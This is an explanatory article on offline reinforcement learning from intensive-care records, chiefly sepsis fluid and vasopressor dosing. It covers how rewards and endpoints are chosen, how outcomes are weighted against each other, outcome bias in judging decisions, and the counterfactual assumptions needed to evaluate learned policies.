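# Reinforcement learning from historical clinical decisions: judging past outcomes, assigning credit and evaluating new policies

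## Turning treatment records into a learning problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm learns to make a sequence of decisions from numerical scores of the results. Researchers have applied it to medical records since the late 2000s. The algorithm derives a rule for treating new patients from the treatments clinicians gave past patients and the outcomes that followed. Much of this work concerns intensive care, and sepsis, a severe complication of infection, has become the standard test case.

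Treatment in intensive care is a sequence of decisions, each of which affects the next. A litre of fluid given at noon alters the patient's blood pressure at four o'clock, and it may also have leaked into the lungs by then, making a second litre unsafe. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes this kind of problem from more common medical uses of AI, such as one-time predictions, because each decision affects both the patient's future health and the treatments still available to the clinician. Whether the noon dose was wise therefore depends partly on what the clinician does at four.

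An algorithm learning to play a video game gets past this difficulty by trial and error, playing an enormous number of times and occasionally making random moves to test their effects. In medicine, a random move would mean giving a patient a random dose. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, call such testing on patients infeasible or even unethical, so most medical applications use offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of past records. These records don't show what would have happened if the clinician had chosen differently.

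### Sepsis and its two drugs

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors measure the damage with the SOFA score, which runs from 0 to 24 and is higher when more organs are failing. The current definition of sepsis requires a rise of at least two points. *Global, regional, and national sepsis incidence and mortality, 1990–2021* (2025) estimates that there were 166 million cases in 2021 and 21.4 million deaths, nearly a third of all deaths worldwide. According to the review *Liberal Versus Restrictive Fluid Therapy in the Early Management of Sepsis* (2026), between 17% and 26% of sepsis patients die in hospital, as do about 45% of those with septic shock, the most dangerous form.

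Blood pressure falls in sepsis because the vessels widen, the heart weakens and fluid seeps out of the circulation. Clinicians raise it mainly by refilling the vessels with intravenous fluid or narrowing them with a vasopressor. Too little of either treatment leaves organs short of blood, but too much fluid can flood the lungs, and vasopressors carry cardiovascular risks.

Nobody knows the right amounts of fluid and vasopressor. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), an international guideline panel, suggests at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, then a vasopressor if blood pressure stays low. It rates the certainty of the evidence as low for the first step and very low for the second. If circulation is still poor after that, the panel suggests either generous or sparing fluids, depending on the patient and the hospital. The ARISE FLUIDS trial,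 which Peake, Macdonald and colleagues published in June 2026, compared an early-vasopressor approach with a fluid-first approach in 1,000 adults at 51 hospitals. Patients fared the same either way, according to *Landmark Australasian Study Finds No Survival Benefit from Earlier Vasopressors*, a statement from MRINZ, the institute that managed the trial in New Zealand. Even when average outcomes are the same, some patients may do better with one approach and some with the other, so a learned dosing rule that adapts to each patient might help.

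### States, actions and rewards

In *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) framed the problem in a way that sepsis studies still use. They divided the records of 17,898 patients, from up to 24 hours before the onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it, into four-hour windows, and treated each window as one decision point.

The *state* is the summary of the patient's condition and history that the algorithm uses at a decision point. Here it is 47 numbers, including age, blood pressure, laboratory results and urine output. The *action* is the treatment choice made in that window. Fluids and vasopressors each have five dose levels. Level 0 means none, and levels 1 to 4 are the quartiles of the non-zero doses that clinicians gave. This makes 25 possible actions, from (0,0), neither drug, to (4,4), a top-quarter dose of both. The action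 excludes antibiotics, surgery and everything else the clinicians did. The *reward* is a number that represents how desirable a result was. Here it is zero in every window except the last, where it is +15 if the patient survived and −15 if the patient died. A reward that comes only at the end is a *terminal reward*; one that comes during treatment, usually for a change in some measurement, is an *intermediate reward*.

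The four-hour window is a compromise. Lu, Shahn and colleagues point out in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (2020) that clinicians adjust these drugs more often than that, and they also tried one-hour windows. Shorter windows match the real decisions better, but they can make the learned rule unstable when the number of patients is limited.

Now take an invented patient, a woman of 64 with pneumonia, whose record is unusually short. She arrives with a mean blood pressure of 58 mm Hg, below the usual target of 65. Her lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, is high at 4.1 mmol/L. The team gives a lot of fluid and no vasopressor. Four hours later the pressure has barely moved and her kidneys are getting worse, so they cut the fluid and start a vasopressor. By the third window she is improving and they reduce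 both. At the end of that window her SOFA score is 5, and she goes on to survive. The algorithm receives three rows:

| Window | State: pressure, lactate, SOFA | Action: fluid, vasopressor | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58, 4.1, 8 | (4,0) | 0 | state in window 2 |
| 2 | 61, 3.4, 9 | (2,2) | 0 | state in window 3 |
| 3 | 68, 2.0, 7 | (1,1) | +15 | end of record |

A *policy* is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The *clinicians' policy* is how the doctors who produced the records tended to act, and the *learned policy* is the rule the algorithm derives.

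### From rows to a recommendation

The algorithm has to compare rewards that arrive at different times. It does so with a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, and a discounted sum:

$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

The formula adds up every reward from window *t* until the record ends at window *T*, multiplying each one by γ once for every window of delay. With γ = 0.9, the woman's survival is worth 15 counted from the third window, 13.5 from the second and 12.15 from the first.

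The discount factor γ determines how far ahead the algorithm looks. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, used 0.95 for sepsis patients whose records averaged 13 windows, so a reward 13 windows away kept about half its weight. *Offline Deep Q* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.7 to emphasize the immediate effects of treatment, which leaves a reward 13 windows away with about 1% of its weight. This would be useless with a terminal reward, and makes sense only because the study gives a reward in every window.

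The *value* of a policy is the expected total discounted reward if clinicians follow it. For example, Gottesman and colleagues set the terminal reward at +100 for survival and −100 for death. In their data, 21% of patients died, so the average terminal reward was 79 − 21 = 58. Discounting this over 13 windows gives the clinicians' policy a value of about 30.

To recommend a treatment the algorithm needs something finer, the worth of each action in each state. This is the Q-value, and the equation that defines it takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman:

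$$Q^{*}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^{*}(s',a') \,\big]$$

In words: the Q-value of giving action *a* in state *s* is the average, over the ways the patient may respond, of the reward received now plus γ times the Q-value of the best action *a′* in the next state *s′*. The asterisk means that every later decision is the best available one. A second version of the equation judges a fixed policy π, such as the clinicians' own, by replacing the best next action with the one that policy would choose:

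$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r + \gamma\, Q^{\pi}(s',a') \,\big], \quad a' \text{ chosen by } \pi$$

The algorithm starts with arbitrary Q-values and corrects them row by row. The woman's third row has no next state, so its target is simply +15. But other patients in a similar state received the same doses and died, so the estimate settles between the two outcomes. Suppose the best action in that state has an estimated value of 12. The second row has a reward of 0, so its target is 0 + 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, and on a later pass the first row takes its target from the second. In this way, credit for survival passes back to earlier decisions. When the estimates stop changing, the learned policy is to give the action with the highest Q-value in each state. It selects from all 25 actions, including any that no clinician tried on such a patient.

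A simpler algorithm could use the same rows to imitate clinicians. It needs only the states and actions, from which it learns the dose a doctor would most likely give. Because it ignores outcomes, it learns equally from patients who died and patients who lived, and it copies bad habits along with good ones. Raghu and colleagues rejected this kind of learning because the medical literature does not settle what good sepsis treatment is, so there are no agreed correct treatments to copy. Reinforcement learning can in principle learn a better policy from imperfect examples.

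An algorithm that predicts death uses the states and the final outcome. It might estimate the woman's risk at 30% on arrival. Her doctors would then know that she is in danger, but not how to treat her. Comparing the predicted risk under each possible dose does not fully solve this problem, because the effect of one action depends on the actions that follow, as Riachi and colleagues note.

### The databases

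Nearly all the studies in this literature that others can check use a few public collections of de-identified records. MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, comes from one Boston hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Its third version, *MIMIC-III Clinical Database*, by Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2016), covers more than 40,000 critical care patients between 2001 and 2012. *MIMIC-IV*, by Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024), describes the current version, which has 94,458 intensive care stays by 65,366 people between 2008 and 2022. It lists fluids, drugs, laboratory results and charted measurements with their times, and dates of death up to a year after discharge. The data are deliberately uncleaned and include implausible values. For data from more hospitals, researchers use the *eICU Collaborative Research Database*, by Pollard, Johnson and colleagues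 (2019), which covers over 200,000 stays at 208 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015.

Studies have reused the sepsis set-up across databases with little change. *medR* (2026) applies the same 25 actions to 7,501 patients from MIMIC-IV, and *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) keeps both the 25 actions and the reward of plus or minus 15 for 19,611 patients from MIMIC-III. The patient groups differ more, with just under 10% of the second paper's patients counted as deaths. In Raghu and colleagues' group, from the same database, 13% died in hospital, and in Gottesman and colleagues' group, 21% died within 90 days.

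### How the field began

Statisticians were working on this problem before it had much to do with AI. They called it dynamic treatment regimes, meaning rules that adapt each stage of treatment to how the patient has responded so far. Researchers first applied reinforcement learning to chronic illness. Guez and colleagues used it for epilepsy in 2008, and Shortreed and colleagues for schizophrenia in 2011. Intensive care followed once its records became available in bulk. In 2016 Nemati and colleagues used neural networks to learn doses of heparin, a blood thinner, and Komorowski and colleagues studied sepsis by sorting patients' conditions into a limited number of clusters and learning a Q-value for each. In 2017 Prasad and colleagues studied weaning patients off ventilators, and Raghu and colleagues used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network estimated Q-values directly from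 the 47 measurements instead of from clusters. Raghu's group estimated that their policies could cut deaths in hospital by up to 3.6 percentage points. Their results table shows 13.9% mortality under the physicians and 11.2% under the best learned policy, a gap of 2.7 points; the gap reaches 3.6 only at the favourable ends of both error ranges. The estimate came from off-policy evaluation, which judges one policy from records that another produced, and no patient had been treated under the learned policies. A year later Komorowski's group published the AI Clinician, the best-known system of this type.

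### The number that is not in the record

In the invented woman's three rows, the states came from monitors and laboratories, and the actions came from the drug charts. Researchers, not the hospital, assigned the rewards of zero, zero and fifteen. The chart shows that she lived, but researchers chose to reward only survival, and only at the end.

They could have chosen otherwise, and within months the same group did. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, kept the 17,898 patients and the 25 actions and added intermediate rewards. A fall in the SOFA score now earns 0.125 per point and a rise costs the same; an unchanged score above zero costs 0.025. A fall in lactate earns up to 2, and a rise costs up to 2. *Offline Deep Q* Estimation with Diffusion Models* makes another choice: the reward in each window is minus the next SOFA score,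 with no separate term for survival. The woman's three rows then look like this:

| Window | Survival only | Survival, SOFA and lactate | Minus next SOFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +1.08 | −9 |
| 2 | 0 | +2.02 | −7 |
| 3 | +15 | +15 | −5 |

The columns use different scales, so values can be compared only within a column. In the middle column the first four hours count in the treatment's favour, because her lactate fell. In the right-hand column they are the worst of her stay, because her SOFA score rose to 9. The chart doesn't show how important these two changes are relative to each other. In the middle column the largest possible reward for lactate equals the reward for a 16-point drop on the 24-point SOFA scale. Raghu and colleagues chose those weights after trying several, and kept them small so that the intermediate rewards would not outweigh the one for survival.

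## Choosing which outcomes count as good

Hospital records contain no reward, so researchers have to choose an endpoint, the outcome by which they judge a course of treatment. Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup, in *Reward the Reward Designer*, call reward design the bottleneck for reinforcement learning on clinical records. Most sepsis studies use death as the endpoint, sometimes with other measures.

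### Death, and when to count it

Death is arguably the least disputable endpoint. Nearly every patient wants to avoid it, and a policy can't lower the death rate by changing a measurement while leaving the patient as ill as before. Riachi and colleagues consider a plain survival-or-death reward simpler than one based on the SOFA score and less prone to misspecification, which means rewarding something the researchers did not intend. But each patient supplies only one piece of information, at the end of the record, so the algorithm needs more patients to learn from and estimates of a new policy's value become less certain.

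Researchers who settle on death still have to decide when to count it. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, trained the AI Clinician on a group of 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III. The share of deaths in that group depends heavily on the date. The last column shows the average terminal reward if survival earns +100 and death −100:

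| Deaths counted up to | Share who died | Admissions, about | Average terminal reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving intensive care | 7.4% | 1,260 | +85 |
| Leaving hospital | 11.3% | 1,930 | +77 |
| 90 days after admission to intensive care | 18.9% | 3,230 | +62 |

The patients, doctors and doses are the same in every row, but about 1,300 admissions change from success to failure between the second row and the third. Every dose in those records then counts as preceding a death instead of a survival. Komorowski and colleagues trained the system on 90-day survival. Their second database, with 79,073 admissions to 128 hospitals, had no 90-day figures, so they tested the policy there against deaths in hospital, a different definition of success from the one used in training.

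Other studies track survival for a much shorter time. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) gives a reward of +100 if the patient is alive at discharge or at the end of the record, which covers at most 80 hours. A patient who is alive at hour 80 but dies in the hospital a week later therefore counts as a success.

*medR* argues for an early date. It counts deaths up to discharge from intensive care, arguing that researchers should judge an algorithm only on what it can control. If a death 60 days after discharge counts against the treatment, it argues, the algorithm may wrongly learn that stabilizing and discharging patients is a poor strategy. This can't happen quite as described in the usual sepsis set-up, because discharge isn't one of the actions. But late deaths do add noise. A patient who leaves hospital in good condition may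 die in the third month from a cancer that no dose of fluid could have affected.

An early date has the opposite fault, because a treatment that damages the kidneys still gets full credit if the patient is alive on that date. Patients care about their condition at the later date, so a study that uses the earlier one to get cleaner data should at least show how its policy changes with the date.

### Deaths that were not failures

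Many deaths in intensive care follow a decision to limit or stop life support. The doctors and the family conclude that treatment can no longer achieve anything the patient would have wanted. The team stops the vasopressor, removes the ventilator and treats pain and breathlessness until the patient dies. A reward based only on survival gives this death the same score as a death from an unnoticed bleed.

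It also distorts what an algorithm learns from the last few rows of the record. These rows show a very sick patient, a vasopressor dose of zero and then a death. The algorithm can easily learn that stopping the drug was a mistake and a high dose would have been better, even though the clinicians had judged that a high dose would only prolong the dying.

A reward based on survival can penalize care that respects a patient's refusal of aggressive treatment. Suppose a man of 88 with advanced cancer arrives with sepsis and has clearly said that he doesn't want a ventilator or a long stay in intensive care. His team gives him antibiotics and a little fluid, and he dies comfortably on the second day. This was good care by his own standards, but it receives a reward of −15 because he died. The AI Clinician's 48 patient variables cover demographics, earlier illnesses, vital signs, laboratory values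 and the fluids and vasopressors given, but not what the patient wanted. For the next patient like him, the learned policy may therefore recommend the treatment he refused.

The date at which survival is measured also matters for patients discharged to hospice, which provides comfort care near the end of life. If a patient dies ten days after leaving hospital, her case is a complete success under a reward based on hospital deaths and a complete failure under one based on deaths within 90 days. Neither reward measures whether she had the death she hoped for. Some of the 1,300 admissions in the AI Clinician's data that are scored differently under the two rewards are probably hospice discharges.

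Hospital records often contain the discharge destination and the patient's code status, which states the resuscitation measures the patient accepts. Researchers can use these entries to exclude patients whose life support was withdrawn. But teams often withdraw support because treatment has failed, so excluding these patients removes many of the failures and makes the treatments that led to them look better than they were. It is safer to add the patient's wishes to the state from the moment the chart records them, so that the algorithm compares patients who wanted similar things. The chart may record those wishes late, however, because families may have made their views known days before anyone entered an order.

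### Life after survival

Other patients survive, but in worse health than they had hoped. *Reinforcement Learning For Survival* (2022) points out that survivors of critical illness face a significant risk of readmission and a shorter life expectancy, so researchers may need to consider patients' condition at discharge. A survival reward gives the policy the same +15 whether a patient returns to work or can no longer get out of bed. High doses of vasopressor can reduce blood flow to the fingers and toes so much that surgeons have to amputate them, and this does not lower the reward either.

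Measures of disability and quality of life would capture these differences, but the public databases hold no interviews with former patients about whether they can dress, walk or remember appointments. A researcher who wants to reward independence therefore usually has no data for calculating that reward.

Better data would not solve the problem statisticians call truncation by death, which is that a patient who has died has no disability score. If researchers average only the survivors' scores, a policy can improve the average by letting the frailest patients die. *Evaluating and Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes Under Truncation by Death* (Park et al., 2025) instead evaluates a policy among "always-survivors", the patients who would live whichever of the treatments they received. Within that group, a difference in disability can't come from a difference in who died. But each patient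 receives only one course of treatment, so researchers can't observe who belongs to the group and must infer membership with a statistical model. This measure also gives no credit for lives saved, so it can supplement mortality as an outcome but can't replace it.

Health economists more often put death and disability on a single scale, with 1 for full health and 0 for death. This removes the gap in the data but requires a number for every condition in between. Disability advocates have long objected to such numbers. If life with a severe disability counts as 0.5, saving someone who already had that disability brings half the reward of saving someone who returns to full health, and an algorithm trained on that reward will accept greater risks to the disabled patient's life. Comparing each survivor's condition with their own condition before the illness avoids this problem, provided that the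 penalty for death is the same for everyone.

### Days free of the ventilator or the hospital

Trials of mechanical ventilation use a compromise measure called ventilator-free days, which is the number of days, usually out of the first 28, that a patient is alive and breathing without the machine. A patient who dies within that period scores zero. The measure places patients on a scale from 0 to 28 instead of in two groups, and it responds to how well clinicians set the ventilator.

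In *Challenges and limitations of using ventilator-free days as an outcome*, Bruhn, Kattan and Cavalcanti (2024) object that the measure gives death the same score as more than 28 days on a ventilator, although patients, relatives and clinicians value the two very differently. The average can also improve when more patients die. Suppose that under one policy 20 of 100 patients die and the survivors spend 14 of the 28 days on the ventilator. The average is 80 × 14 / 100, or 11.2 ventilator-free days. Under another policy 25 die, but the survivors need only 12 days on the ventilator, and the average is 75 × 16 / 100, or 12. An algorithm that maximizes this reward will choose the second policy, under which five more patients die.

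A treatment can affect deaths and time on the ventilator differently. In the ARMA trial of ventilation with smaller breaths, which Bruhn and colleagues cite, 24% of patients died within 28 days, against 34% with larger breaths. Survivors in the two groups spent almost the same time on the ventilator, 8.9 and 8.6 days, so a reward based only on shorter ventilation would have missed the reduction in deaths. In LaSRS, a trial of steroids for persistent lung injury, the results pointed to less time on the ventilator but more deaths.

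Statisticians have looked for ways to include time on the ventilator without letting it outweigh survival. *Alternative approaches to analyzing ventilator-free days, mortality and duration of ventilation* (Serpa, Bailey and colleagues, 2024) simulated several, including the win ratio. This method pairs each patient in one treatment group with each patient in the other. If only one of the two survived, that patient's group wins. Time on the ventilator is compared only if survival doesn't determine the winner.

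Length of stay is easy to measure and easy to exploit. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, notes that it can reward premature discharge. An early death also shortens a stay. Length of stay also depends on things unrelated to treatment, such as whether a nursing home has a free bed. Hospital-free days partly fix these problems. *Individualized treatment rule for early steroid use in hospitalized patients*, which concerns pneumonia, counts days alive outside hospital within 28 days of admission and gives zero to anyone who dies during the stay. But a patient who is sent home too early and dies there a week later still contributes seven hospital-free days.

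### Organ function

Researchers like measures of organ function as intermediate rewards because these are available every few hours, close in time to the decisions that affected them. However, they are the weakest of the candidate definitions of success. The standard warning, given in guidelines by Gottesman and colleagues, is that an algorithm rewarded only for reaching blood pressure targets may give excessive doses of vasopressor and cause long-term harm. Such doses can keep blood pressure on target while severely reducing blood flow to the gut and limbs.

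The SOFA score covers six organ systems and is harder to satisfy, but its calculation includes treatment. Low blood pressure without drugs adds one point, whereas any dose of norepinephrine, the usual vasopressor, adds three or four. Starting the drug therefore worsens the patient's score and stopping it improves the score, whatever happens to the organs. *medR* also found that rewards built only from such measurements did not track mortality well in its data. It reported signs that, when bonuses for stability were combined with a reward for the final outcome, policies collected the bonuses by keeping patients stable without making them better.

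### Three patients in three different orders

The choice of endpoint matters because these endpoints often lead to different judgments of the same outcome. For example, three hypothetical patients with sepsis might all need a ventilator and all leave hospital alive.

Patient A improves quickly, comes off the ventilator after 3 days and goes home on day 9. He dies of a second infection on day 60. Patient B's organs recover fastest, but severe muscle weakness keeps her on the ventilator for 20 days. On day 90 she is in a nursing home and can't dress herself. Patient C's organs recover slowly and he needs the ventilator for 10 days. By day 90 he is living at home as he did before he got sick.

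| Patient | Survival to day 90 | Ventilator-free days, of 28 | Fall in SOFA over 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −15 | 25 | 5 |
| B | +15 | 8 | 8 |
| C | +15 | 18 | 2 |

The survival reward ranks patients B and C joint first and A last. The reward for ventilator-free days ranks them A, C, B, and the reward for organ function ranks them B, A, C. Most people would rather be patient C than either of the others, but none of the three rewards ranks him alone in first place. If researchers count only deaths in hospital, all three patients earn the same reward, +15.

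Adding the measures together requires weights, and the choice of weights can change which patient has the best outcome. If survival to day 90 is worth 1 point and each ventilator-free day is worth *w*/28 points, patient A, who died, scores 25*w*/28, B scores 1 + 8*w*/28 and C scores 1 + 18*w*/28. When *w* is below about 1.6, C ranks first, B second and A third. Above that, A ranks ahead of B, and when *w* is above 4, A ranks first.

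### Who sets the exchange rate

A weight of this kind sets how much one outcome counts relative to another. At *w* = 4, seven extra days without a ventilator count exactly as much as being alive on day 90. Few doctors would agree to that if asked, but it is easy to overlook in code.

One of the two policies in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (Romero-Hernández and Camara, 2026) aims to reduce both pain and deaths up to 30 days after discharge. Its reward formula divides pain by the highest possible score and averages it over the stay, so maximum pain throughout a stay carries a penalty of 1. A death carries a penalty of 10. Before discounting, one death therefore counts the same as ten entire stays in the worst pain the scale allows. That ratio may or may not be reasonable. Romero-Hernández and Camara deliberately put survival first, but they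 chose the ratio, along with the settings of their neural networks, by the size of the prediction errors on a validation set. Those errors show how well a network has learned a reward, which gives no information about how much pain a year of life is worth.

Zhao argues that the weights in a reward function embed judgements about timing, severity and trade-offs, and that studies should document who chose the objective and whose outcomes count. Researchers usually choose the objective, with advice from clinicians. Gottesman and colleagues say that rewards require clinicians' input. Clinicians are well placed to judge whether a blood pressure is safe, but they have no special authority on whether a patient would accept a greater risk of death for a better chance of living independently. Patients differ on this, which is why doctors ask them, but a single reward function applies the same trade-off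 to everyone.

A reward based only on survival still involves a choice about how to weigh outcomes, because it gives every other outcome a weight of zero. Almost everyone agrees that survival matters, but far fewer would agree to ignore all other outcomes.

Some designs reduce the need to set an exchange rate between outcomes. *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies* (2023) keeps the main reward, typically based on mortality, separate from frequent but noisy laboratory signals. The algorithm first uses all the rewards to rule out actions, then learns from the main reward alone which of the remaining actions is best, so the final choice never weighs a laboratory value against survival. Zhao argues that researchers should not write absolute prohibitions only as large negative rewards, because enough small gains can outweigh the penalty. Other researchers train a range of policies that balance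 survival and length of stay differently, and leave the choice of balance to the bedside, where the patient or family can take part.

### Comparing one reward with another

If two rewards produce different policies, a researcher needs a measure of success to decide which policy is better, but the two rewards already define success differently.

In *IntelliLung*, a study of ventilator settings, Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) argued that mortality depends too much on the underlying disease to be a good measure of ventilation. They used records of 12,572 patients and about 1.25 million hours of ventilation, from three databases in the United States and Europe. With clinicians, they built a reward from three parts. Each hour, the policy gains up to 1 point for keeping seven measurements, including blood acidity, oxygen and heart rate, within safe ranges. It also loses 1 point each hour, so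 it can't increase its reward by keeping the patient on the ventilator. The third part, also added every hour, is a share of the ventilator-free days the patient eventually achieved.

They compared this with a terminal reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, and with a combination of that terminal reward and the safe ranges. For each reward they checked whether the learned Q-values were higher in courses of treatment where the patient spent more time within the safe ranges, and in those that were shorter:

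| Reward | Correlation with time in safe ranges | Correlation with length of ventilation |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator-free days and safe ranges | 0.37 | −0.33 |
| Mortality | −0.04 | −0.31 |
| Mortality and safe ranges | 0.04 | −0.33 |

The contrast between 0.37 and −0.04 is weak evidence for Yousuf and colleagues' view that their reward fits the medical aims better. That reward includes time in the safe ranges, so a high correlation mostly confirms that the algorithm learned what the researchers rewarded. The three rewards are practically equal on length of ventilation, which was the researchers' primary objective.

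The reward in the third row also included the safe ranges, but the correlation was still close to zero because a terminal reward of 100 points outweighed hourly rewards of 1 point or less. This result reflects the relative size of the rewards more than the use of mortality as an endpoint, and a smaller penalty for death might have let both affect the result. Yousuf and colleagues saw the same effect when they gave their reward for ventilator-free days only at the end. If its weight was too high, the hourly rewards stopped mattering.

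The winning reward's safe range for heart rate starts at 70 beats a minute and its safe range for oxygen saturation stops at 96%, so a recovering patient with a heart rate of 65 and a saturation of 98% loses points on both. The reward also departs from the usual rule that death scores zero. Patients who die after coming off the ventilator get credit for the days between leaving it and dying, which distinguishes them from patients who die on it. On a 28-day scale, a patient who comes off the ventilator on day 5 and dies on day 20 therefore scores 15, the same as a survivor who needed the ventilator for 13 days.

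*medR* has a similar circularity. In its sepsis experiment, the estimated value was −45 for the policy trained only on mortality, −13 for the policy trained only on the SOFA score and −55 for the clinicians' policy. These estimates used a separate reward function that a language model had generated, so the mortality policy's low score shows that it did badly by that function, not that the function is a better standard than survival.

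Researchers can avoid circular evaluation by judging every policy on an outcome they care about for its own sake. *DeepEN* (2025), a study of tube feeding in 11,378 patients, varied the total of its intermediate rewards from zero to half the reward for survival. The estimated reduction in deaths was greatest when the total was one fifth of the survival reward, and larger totals increasingly drew the policy away from survival. *Position* (2024), a critical review of learned treatment rules, changed the reward while keeping the evaluation method fixed, and found that performance varied considerably. Zhao would make such checks a main analysis. In his view, if a small change in the reward produces a very different policy, the researchers have found a flaw in how they specified the problem and cannot claim to have found the best policy.

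The sedation study by Romero-Hernández and Camara also used deaths as an outside check, this time on a reward for a short-term goal. They trained one policy to reduce pain and another to reduce both pain and deaths, using 47,144 intensive care stays, with a fifth held back for testing. Then they measured how closely the clinicians' doses had matched each policy. Patients had less pain when the doses were closer to either policy. But more patients died within 30 days of discharge when the doses were closer to the pain-only policy (a correlation of 0.12), and fewer died when they were closer to the joint policy (−0.32).

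These results may show directly that leaving survival out of the reward is dangerous, but both correlations may also partly reflect how sick the patients were to begin with. The pain-only policy favoured the kind of heavy opioid doses that clinicians gave to patients with many other illnesses, while the joint policy moved away from those doses as the number of illnesses rose. Patients with many other illnesses die more often whatever sedative they receive.

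## Why a good outcome does not prove a good decision

The algorithm uses rewards to compare decisions, but a reward describes what happened to a patient, and one patient's result is poor evidence of how good a decision was. Suppose 8% of patients die from an operation, while the rest lose their chest pain and live about five years longer. If a doctor recommends it to 100 similar patients, about eight will die. The doctor made the same decision each time on the same information, so the advice to those who died was as good as the advice to those who survived.

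### Outcome bias

People find this hard to apply. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students 15 short medical cases, including one about that operation. The students rated the thinking behind each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The physician's decision to operate received an average rating of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died, although nothing else in the case had changed. Across seven matched pairs of cases, the version with the good result averaged 0.70 points higher.

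The students knew all the probabilities the physician knew, so they learned nothing more about the decision from the patient's death. Baron and Hershey asked eight of them whether results should count. Seven said no, yet they had given higher ratings after good results. Another experiment used bets on a fair roulette wheel instead of patients, so readers had no reason to suspect that the decision-maker knew more than they did, and ratings were still higher when the bet won.

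The first experiment was small, and each student saw both versions of a case, so many repeated their earlier answer. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. They rated the decision 1.78 on average after success and 0.68 after failure. Most of them, unlike the students, thought the result should count. But the 44 who thought it should not count still gave higher ratings after success, 1.71 against 0.96.

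Doctors judge each other the same way. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 anesthesiologists to review 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed. Each case had an original and an altered version, which differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of reviewers who called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28 points.

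In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025), 62 supervisors of Dutch trainee doctors graded trainees who had settled on one diagnosis without testing for another. The average grade was 6.26 if the patient recovered and 5.25 if they came to harm. The pass mark is 6, so the patient's outcome alone moved the average from a pass to a fail.

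The bias varies with the case and with who is judging it. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* tested 191 doctors, most of them emergency physicians, and found the bias in three of four cases. The exception was a case written to show excellent care. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, found that the bias also affected patient safety specialists, though less than the public. Researchers who ask clinicians to grade old decisions should therefore hide the outcomes from them.

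Outcomes are still useful evidence in some situations. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result can be a clue to what the decision-maker knew, if nobody recorded it, and that a series of similar decisions shows how likely each result is. Reinforcement learning uses outcomes in the second way, averaging over many similar patients to estimate a Q-value, so one lucky survivor has little influence. But averaging removes only the effect of luck. If the patients who received a dose were sicker from the start than those who did not, adding more patients makes the estimate more precise but does not correct the bias.

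Intermediate rewards can lead to a related mistake, which is crediting the last treatment for an improvement it didn't cause. Patients often improve for unrelated reasons. Redelmeier and Shafir (2024), in *Post Hoc Bias in Treatment Decisions*, gave scenarios to 1,497 patients and 100 clinicians. Both groups were more willing to continue a dubious treatment if a slight improvement had followed it, even though the improvement could have been a coincidence. For the invented woman with pneumonia, the reward in the first window was +1.08, mostly because her lactate fell from 4.1 to 3.4, but it might have fallen just as far with half the fluid.

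### What would have happened otherwise

Whether the fluid helped her depends on how her outcome compares with what would have happened under a different treatment. Let $R^{a}$ be the total reward a patient would collect if clinicians took action *a* now and then followed some agreed policy. In the sepsis set-up, each patient has 25 such numbers, one for each combination of doses, and the hospital records at most one of them. An action is a good decision in state *s* if its average $R^{a}$ over patients in that state is at least as high as that of any other action.

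The definition averages over patients who looked alike at the time, so whether a decision counts as good depends on what the doctor could have known. A doctor who gives penicillin to a patient with no known allergy has decided well, even if the patient turns out to be allergic and would have done better on another drug.

Records contain only the average reward among patients who actually received *a*. For a single decision, this equals the average that defines a good decision if both steps in the following line hold:

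$$\mathbb{E}[R^{a}\mid s] \;=\; \mathbb{E}[R^{a}\mid s,\, A=a] \;=\; \mathbb{E}[R\mid s,\, A=a]$$

The step from the left to the middle is valid only if, within a state, the patients who received *a* would have responded to it like everyone else in that state. This requires that no unrecorded factor influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

The step from the middle to the right assumes consistency, meaning that the recorded reward is the one that action *a*, as the researchers defined it, would produce. Broad dose categories make this assumption harder to defend. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) groups all fluid doses above 960 millilitres in four hours into its top level. A patient who received one litre and another who received three therefore have the same action in the data, and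 their average result does not describe either dose.

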